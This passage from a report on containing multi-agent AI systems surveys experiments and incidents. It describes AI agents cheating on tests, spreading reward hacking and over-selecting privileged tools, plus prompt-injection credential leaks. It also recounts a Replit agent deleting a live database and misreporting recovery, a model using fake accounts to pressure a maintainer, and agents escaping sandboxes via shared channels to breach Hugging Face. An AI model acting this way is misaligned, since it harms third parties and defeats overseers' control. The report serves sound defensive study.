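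Zhou and colleagues tested a stricter method, in which the harness checks that a message contains the required evidence and fetches it again from the source if the check fails. Success rose from 55.6% to 100% when messages were incomplete, and from 50.0% to 100% when the evidence identified the wrong item. The check made almost no difference when messages were lost or duplicated. Those faults required resending messages and removing duplicates.

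The method depends on a clean second copy. In a further test, it rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first hand-off, but none when the fault also affected the fetched copy. If an amount looks suspicious, the invoice agent's harness should therefore go back to the original email in a fresh session, and preferably to the purchase order as well. Fetching evidence only after a failed check also took about 15% fewer requests than a sequential team would make if it fetched everything twice.

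A correct final result doesn't prove that the hand-offs worked. In one set of flat runs, every task succeeded, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence, and the spare copy happened to save the result. Counting only completed tasks would have made the faults look harmless.

### Ninety-five failed runs

Experimenters choose where to plant an error, so Wang and colleagues looked at where errors start when nobody plants them. They examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, and traced each failure back to the earliest fault that led to it. Claude annotated the runs, reading each one in full in a separate session. The paper reports no comparison with human annotators using the same method.

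The annotation can be partially checked against 88 of the runs, in which people had already marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs, earlier in many of the others, and later in only 11 runs. An earlier placement doesn't necessarily contradict the human label, since a false assumption may enter the plan well before anyone acts on it.

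In those 88 runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42% of the 95 failures, and invented facts or results started 26%. Ten failures began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. Because the agents doing the work had separate contexts, they never saw the original task, the only text that could have corrected the mistake. A harness can avoid this by sending the user's original request to every subagent along with the manager's instructions.

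In 68 runs, or 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully. It does show that a subagent given the right information may not use it.

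Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

Wang and colleagues judged that rolling the agent's own state back to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

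The share would probably be lower for an agent that makes payments, because a restore can't undo them. None of the sampled runs had a lasting effect on an outside system, and in 92 of them the agents changed nothing in a shared or third-party system.

The annotators also judged which safeguards could have detected the error and reached the affected part of the run. An independent checker that reads the unused evidence qualified in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%, and checking beliefs against the outside world before acting in 43%. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, so these figures are only judgements about what might have worked. They do agree with the message experiments that a checker needs evidence beyond the result it is checking.

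In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the source collection, the orchestrator stopped because the model provider's content filter rejected a request, not because any agent made a mistake. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found these cases by searching the raw text, so identifying them didn't depend on Claude's judgement. In a divided run, an invented answer would reach the next subtask looking like a normal result. When a subagent stops early, the harness should pass on an explicit failure and leave the result blank.

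## What partitioning does about a misaligned model

A misaligned model is harder to contain than one that misreads an invoice or acts on a forged email. Several designs described so far assume that at least one model in the run is trustworthy. The subtasks also usually all run on the same model, so if it misbehaves in one, it may misbehave in the rest.

CaMeL, for example, runs whatever program its planner writes. Suppose someone tells the invoice agent to clear its backlog by noon, and the planner leaves out the line that compares each invoice with its purchase order. No untrusted text has influenced the plan, so the run still has control-flow integrity, but the agent pays bills nobody owes. Progent has a milder version of this problem, because a model writes its first policy.

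A payment tool that accepts only the amount on a purchase order would still reject the unmatched invoices. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) rely on limits of this kind in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. They treat the planner, the subagents and everything in their contexts as potentially adversarial, and trust mainly the software that issues credentials and the access checks in the services themselves. An agent in their design has little authority by default and can draw more for short periods from a limited budget, which caps the extra authority it can hold however it behaves. The design is still a proposal, and they leave open how well it would work.

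### Failures that happen together

In the expected-loss model, dividing the ten assets evenly among the four subtasks reduced the average loss from 0.394 to 0.10, assuming that each subtask failed independently 1% of the time. If all four instead fail together in 1% of runs, perhaps because the same deadline pushes the model towards the same shortcut in each, dividing the assets does not reduce the average loss. The undivided run loses 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 on average, and the divided run loses 0.01 × (4 × 2.5) = 0.10.

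| How the subtasks fail | Average loss, undivided | Average loss, divided | Chance that a divided run loses everything within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.394 | 0.10 | 1 in 100 million |
| Half independently, half together | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 in 200 |
| Always together | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 in 100 |
| Always together, with four assets withheld | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 in 100 |

(In the second row, there is a 0.5% chance that all four subtasks fail together and a further 0.5% chance for each one separately.)

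The average for the divided run stays at 0.10 in the first three rows because each subtask puts its own 2.5 assets at risk 1% of the time, whatever the others do. The undivided run improves because one failure is enough to lose everything, and the failures now fall in fewer runs. The divided run's worst case gets worse. It almost never loses more than a quarter of the assets at once when failures are independent, but it loses all ten or none when they are shared.

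The last row assumes that the four subtasks together need only six of the ten assets. If the company withholds the other four, such as its payroll records, the average loss falls to 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. A perimeter around the whole run can withhold these assets as well as inner boundaries can. Against a model that misbehaves everywhere at once, removing unnecessary permissions is therefore more useful than dividing the necessary ones among subtasks.

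How often a model's failures would actually coincide depends partly on whether they are systematic or random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that recurs in every attempt, and variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next. A model that always approves unmatched invoices near a deadline is biased, so four sessions of it will probably all approve them. If the model only occasionally approves one, for no consistent reason, the error is variance, and separate sessions should mostly fail at different times.

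In the frontier models tested, variance accounted for a larger share of error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is mildly encouraging for dividing long runs, since random failures are the kind that separate sessions can contain. But the models were Claude Sonnet 4 and others of its generation, most of the errors were wrong answers or faulty code, and only some of the tests covered alignment. The result also suggests that short subtasks would have a larger share of systematic failures than one long run, even if they had fewer failures overall.

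### Using different models

A company could try to prevent shared failures by running the email subtask on one developer's model and the payment subtask on another's. If the boundaries were perfect and the models equally reliable, this wouldn't change the average loss. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1% of runs, independently of each other, and each controls half the assets. The average loss is still 0.10, but the chance of losing everything falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

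If the second model misbehaves 5% of the time instead, the average loss rises to 0.01 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.30, three times the average with the better model everywhere. Mixing models can therefore protect against a catastrophe while making ordinary losses more common.

Using different models helps more when one checks another's work. If a fraudulent payment requires both models to misbehave and each does so in 1% of runs, it happens once in 10,000 runs when their misbehavior is independent, and once in 200 when the second model misbehaves in half of the runs where the first does.

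Studies of ordinary mistakes suggest that models from different developers are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

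Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are especially tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. They also measured how differently 38 models wrote, using a compression program that exploits patterns two texts share. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, correlated failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore roughly halve correlated failure above chance, but a different company name is a poor guide to dissimilarity.

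The correlation can be much higher on particular tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1–0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right less often (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer.

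Letting different models discuss their work doesn't reliably help either. In one experiment in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), several agents scored job applicants over successive rounds, and the researchers told one agent to favour stereotypical candidates. The bias spread to the other agents and remained after the researchers removed the biased one. Teams that mixed models had the same problems as teams that didn't. However, the agents saw one another's scores and reasons in every round, so the result supports separating contexts as much as it counts against relying on diversity.

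*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), however, argues that copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same strategy without communicating, and cites an experiment by Keppo and colleagues (2025) in which mixing algorithms reduced collusion. Collusion is closer to misconduct than a wrong answer in a law quiz is. Nobody seems to have measured whether models from different developers would misbehave in the same invoice run, which is what the company would need to know.

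### How often models overreach or cheat

Most evidence about misconduct comes from testing one agent at a time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offered three narrow tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. For example, an agent that needed to read a calendar could choose between a calendar reader and a tool with access to the whole workspace, including email and files. The narrow tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection.

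Six of the 11 agents used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B to under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but chose one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

This behaviour need not involve a hidden goal, since the agents were allowed to use every tool and were trying to finish the task. It still increases the damage that a later mistake or attack could do. It is also a problem for divided runs, where tight limits may cause more failed calls. If the order lookup fails in the matching subtask and the agent has a tool that exports the entire database, it may well use that tool. The harness can prevent this by leaving the export tool out of that subtask.

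Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop it from using unnecessarily powerful tools. One such method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of using these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at this problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added each tool's privilege level to its description and tested eight models on the same 544 scenarios. This reduced unnecessary choices of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not. For most models, though, the label mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the narrow ones had failed. Combining the label with an instruction to use the least privilege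 worked better. In the best case, the agent completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

Cheating is closer to misalignment in the usual sense. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using and finished without reporting it. A rule that let the agent delete only its own team's files would have prevented that damage, but it would not have made the model more honest.

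Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so models from one developer can differ greatly. Not every instance of cheating would cost the invoice company money, and these rates can't simply replace the 1% in the expected-loss model. But average loss in that model rises roughly in proportion to the failure rate, with or without inner boundaries. A company choosing between these models could gain more from picking a reliable one than from dividing the run.

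A low score on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test. But when the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on five models from these two developers, all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute had not prompted them to cheat, and it calls its measured rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

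### The little direct evidence

There is very little direct evidence about how partitioning affects a misaligned model. No published experiment appears to have run such a model with and without inner boundaries and compared the damage. The closest research is on whether cheating spreads from one agent to another.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions prohibited working around the test but allowed agents to report it. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In a separate experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the team's record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. These agents all ran on the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated,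 and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A fresh context considerably reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the best available evidence that an inner boundary can contain misconduct, but the boundary didn't remove the model's underlying tendency to cheat, since about a third of agents cheated even when they hadn't seen an accepted cheat.

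Detecting cheats was less effective than keeping other agents from seeing them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the spread. Deleting it would be a sensible precaution in a divided run, where a subagent rarely needs to see another subagent's failed attempts.

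Using different models for different agents doesn't reliably stop cheating from spreading between them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models in a way that led them to cheat, then showed those models' code to agents built on other models. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Cheating also spread through written plans and shared memory. An orchestrator could make the problem worse by sending more work to the cheating agents, whose code appeared to pass its tests more often. Code review let fewer cheats through, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

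Das, Tay and colleagues reported in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (October 2026) that a misaligned goal can also pass to later sessions through stored notes. The invoice agent has little need for free-form notes from one morning to the next, so its harness could limit what it carries over to a list of paid bills with fixed fields.

Narrow contexts also make a well-behaved subagent less likely to recognise a harmful plan, because it sees only its own step. *FailureScope* (2026) found that some models carry out a harmful aim when it is divided into parts that each look harmless, while another stops partway. A check on the run's combined effects, like Cordon's, could catch some of these plans.

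## Reports from deployed agents and incidents

Companies that build agents have begun to publish how they contain them and what has gone wrong. Most of the work they describe is on the boundary around a whole run. Few products separate the parts of a run from each other, and in several incidents the only limit on the agent was a sentence in its instructions.

### Three designs at Anthropic

In *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, Anthropic compares three of its products:

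| Product | Where Claude's code runs | What the code can reach | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai (chat) | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files that disappear after the session | Nothing |
| Claude Code | The user's computer, in a sandbox that the operating system enforces | Can read files and write in the project folder, but has no network access by default | Requests to go beyond these limits |
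| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user has chosen | Which folder to share |

The container in the chat product limits damage the most, but Claude can't work on the user's own files there. Anthropic's work to secure it was mostly conventional, such as isolating customers' sessions from each other.

Claude Code needs access to the user's files and command line to be useful. Its users are mostly programmers, so Anthropic at first relied on them to read each proposed command and decide whether to allow it. Claude Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic didn't expect its users to judge shell commands, so a virtual machine enforces a fixed limit instead. Passwords stay in the computer's own password store, and the virtual machine gets only a temporary token with narrower permissions, which can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's login. Users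 can also share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

At first, the whole agent, including the harness, ran inside Cowork's virtual machine. Whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic considers moving the harness a minor change for security, since the virtual machine still limits the code Claude runs. But a tool that runs outside has the same access as any other program the user installs, so the company that deploys Cowork has to choose tools carefully.

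Anthropic hadn't foreseen that the isolation would also prevent companies' security software from inspecting activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but they can't monitor the agent live.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked permission before every file change, shell command or network connection, and users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%, because Claude can do most things inside it without asking. Anthropic doesn't report whether users judge the remaining requests more carefully.

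Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. Supervising an agent this way depends on the user noticing that it has gone off course, which gets harder as commands become more complicated or several agents work at once.

Anthropic has since added an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and about 83% of overeager ones, meaning commands that go beyond what the user wanted. If a run included five overeager commands and the classifier's errors were independent, at least one would get through 61% of the time (1 − 0.83⁵). Anthropic therefore recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one. O'Rahilly and Kaviani later used their deliberately weakened sandboxes to test and tune auto mode.

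### Data that left by a permitted route

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher posed as an attacker and emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt read like ordinary setup instructions, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats.

These were repeats of a single prompt, so 96% isn't a general success rate for such attacks. The exercise does reveal a weakness in defences that check whether an action fits the user's wishes, because here the user gave the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the connection. Dividing the run would have helped only if no part with the credentials had an open connection or could pass the credentials to a part that had one.

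After the exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the working prompt on Slack. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the discussion to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

An outsider reported that Claude Cowork uploaded a user's documents to an attacker's account after reading a file with hidden instructions. The user didn't have to type anything harmful. The file also contained an access key for the attacker's account, and the proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination, which was Anthropic's own servers.

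Anthropic now treats allowlisting an address as permission to use everything the service at that address offers. To fix the leak, it added a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards requests to Anthropic only if they carry that machine's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) also distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. Its example is a gym's agent whose permissions specified which interface it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. The invoice agent would have the same flaw if its developer allowed it to contact the bank without limiting the accounts and amounts.

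According to Anthropic, the standard components in its products, such as gVisor and the software that runs virtual machines, have been dependable, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. Three flaws in Claude Code were also in software that Anthropic wrote. Claude Code processed parts of a project before asking the user whether to trust it, so a malicious project could run its own code.

Standard virtual machines may be less dependable against models with strong hacking skills. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a blog post from the security company Trail of Bits concluding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber, because there are too many places to attack. This is compatible with Anthropic's record, which comes from products whose users mostly want help with code or documents, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber specialises in security work.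 A virtual machine is probably still a good choice for the invoice agent, whose main risk is a fraudulent payment.

### How far products divide a run

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source assistants that run on the user's computer and can use their email, files and calendar. The best known, OpenClaw, had accumulated more than 100 published vulnerabilities since its release in November 2025. The other three were IronClaw, which is designed primarily for security, Nanobot, which has a small codebase, and NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a protective layer.

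All four put trusted and untrusted text together in a single context, as in the undivided invoice run. They also enforce file access limits at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, an arrangement OpenSSH abandoned more than 20 years ago.

Even the security-focused assistant has both weaknesses, which suggests that inner boundaries are rare in this kind of product. Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, whose makers control the environment more tightly. Some coding agents, such as Claude Code, offer inner boundaries, but a developer has to set them up. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents now includes sandboxed execution, according to AI News, so developers no longer have to assemble it themselves. Sandboxed execution makes a perimeter easier to build, but by itself it doesn't separate the subtasks inside.

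Developers also disagree about whether inner boundaries are worth adding. In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes adding subagents to an agent he built for use inside his company. Each subagent has its own prompt and can use either a list of permitted tools or all of its parent agent's tools. The parent chooses which files it can see. Larson expected the main benefits to be shorter contexts and parallel work. He doubted that giving subagents less access made the system "meaningfully better" for security, though he said it could add some friction if separate subagents handled outside material and internal data.

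Larson ran no attacks and gives little argument for his doubt, but it fits the research on subagents that exchange prose. Through boundary laundering, an ordinary summary of a hostile web page could influence the subagent that has internal access. The doubt is less convincing when the harness limits what the subagents can pass to each other. Anthropic warns about trust escalation but also notes that a subagent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted material and returning only structured facts.

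### Which incidents come to light

Published incident reports overrepresent boundaries that failed. If an injected instruction takes over the invoice agent's email subagent but can't make a payment because the subagent has no payment tool, the company may never notice, and it has little reason to publish a report if it does. Published reports also rarely give the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, and most concern the perimeter.

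Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The report is unusual in giving the number of runs searched. Anthropic found three of the incidents among about 141,000 records of runs in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, or about one in 47,000. The search missed some runs, including the one that contained the fourth incident.

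Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Dividing four by 481 million does not give an escape rate, because most of these runs may have had no open connection to misuse, and Claude may have missed some cases. The figures also don't measure how often a boundary between subtasks holds.

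### Limits that existed only as instructions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which contained records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

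The boundary here was Lemkin's instruction, and nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent's credentials allowed it to change the live database, so the database accepted the deletion as authorised. The damage was limited because the data could be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones. This is one of the few incidents where an inner boundary is the obvious remedy, because an agent can write and test most code without access to live data.

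In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident while testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

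AISI reviewed 122 runs across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's security staff discovered the problem when they noticed data leaving the test system. No technical limit separated the simulated targets from real ones, and the worst outcome was avoided because an outside project didn't accept the malicious code. AISI found no evidence of harm.

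Clearer instructions might not have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent problems.

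AISI paused its riskiest tests and committed to tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the tests, and a review of how it designs them. AISI says it had made enough progress by October 1 to resume most of its testing. All three changes apply to whole runs, which makes sense for a hacking test because the model needs every skill and tool it has been given but should have no route to the outside world.

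### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident in the same month reveals more about boundaries between agents. During security tests, OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

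Each run had its own container, and agents in different runs weren't supposed to communicate. But they installed software through the same internal package service, and many runs used the same credential for it, according to OpenAI's technical report. Although these were separate runs, the arrangement closely resembles a single run whose subtasks have separate sandboxes but use the same service.

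The boundary between the runs failed gradually:

- **May 12:** An agent that needs a missing file leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents find such notes and begin to leave their own.
- **Late May:** Agents reach the internet through the service. An internal team notices some of this activity.
- **June 27:** An alert leads staff to the agents' message board. The staff on call advise that the test doesn't need to stop.
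- **July 4–7:** The agents' traffic crashes the service. OpenAI takes it offline, tightens access and resumes the tests.
- **July 8:** Agents find another way to leave messages and start a new message board.
- **July 10–13:** Agents share credentials that they have found on the internet and break into Hugging Face.
- **July 19–20:** After another alert, OpenAI stops the tests and discovers the connection with Hugging Face.

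The agents did not need a vulnerability to start their first message board, because the shared credential let them write to the service. Closing that route worked only until they found another. In the expected-loss model, the service raised q because an agent that discovered a weakness could share it with all the others.

The messages also changed what agents did. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because that was outside its task. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A harness that accepted authorisation only from the user's side would have rejected the go-ahead, even if the agent treated it as valid.

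Some boundaries did hold. On July 9, network controls blocked an agent that had already taken full control of the virtual machine around its container, though it later got out through the package service. Agents also took over one customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, but Modal says they didn't breach the platform's own isolation, so the kind of partition that had failed at OpenAI protected Modal's other customers.

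Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. It seems to have avoided some further damage by luck. Agents had replaced a trusted piece of software in the package service with an altered version, which other runs could have loaded, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. On July 19, agents using a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service and used them to regain administrator access. Clearing shared storage between runs, or between subtasks, would remove such leftovers.

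Most of the pressure to break out came from tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now trains models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken. A harness can support this by accepting failure reports from subtasks.

The risk in OpenAI's products is probably lower than the incident suggests, because the tests ran without the usual safeguards. In a later experiment, using ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in the best case. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That alert might not have been enough to prevent the breach, since staff had seen warning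 signs in May and June and let the tests continue.

### Green's warning about shared channels

Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, who points out that during the breach, agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages. These instructions changed what the recipients did. Green compares this to a computer worm, which needs a way to take over one machine and a way to reach the next. Email, Slack and shared documents could connect independently deployed assistants in the same way.

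Green predicts a worm that would spread among deployed assistants. He notes that OpenAI has shown models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, but that nobody has yet seen one spreading in the wild. He also criticises OpenAI's staff for rebuilding the package service without fixing a known, weeks-old flaw in its operating system. Better isolation wouldn't have made up for ignoring warnings and delaying repairs.

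His argument about shared channels also applies within a single run. The invoice agent's four subtasks could run in perfect sandboxes and still share a ledger with a free-text "notes" column. A hijacked email subtask could write an instruction in that column as part of an otherwise valid entry, and the payment subtask might read it. The developer would need to list every place where one subtask can write and another can read, then remove the free text or hide it from the models that don't need it.

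### OpenAI's later changes

On July 20, OpenAI began requiring a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment. It initially blocked all outgoing connections and later removed the package service. Its technical report recommends several overlapping but independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them.

OpenAI then had its own models attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October. The tests of communication between tasks come closest to testing inner boundaries, since they check whether supposedly separate agents can influence each other. The findings also support Trail of Bits' doubts about virtual machines.

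In another incident, on September 20, an agent in training used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop didn't work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was in that class, staff took about five times that long to stop the run.

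OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the arrangements that followed, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes them in detail. Models in training now work offline behind three layers: a sandbox that limits their permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher's program having its own stop function. If the central system fails, the models' output stops too.

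OpenAI cites the scale of its research as one reason for these controls. It once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. A perimeter around the whole project would still let one agent's mistake or misconduct reach thousands of others.

OpenAI loosens the isolation when its employees start using a new model in their daily work, before its public release. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack, its source code and some internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. Employees who use OpenAI's coding agent normally have to turn on an automatic review that sends risky actions to them for a decision. 日本時事新聞's account mentions no separate permissions for different parts of a run at this stage. Yet an agent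 that can read Slack and change source code has much the same problem as an invoice agent that can read strangers' emails and make payments.
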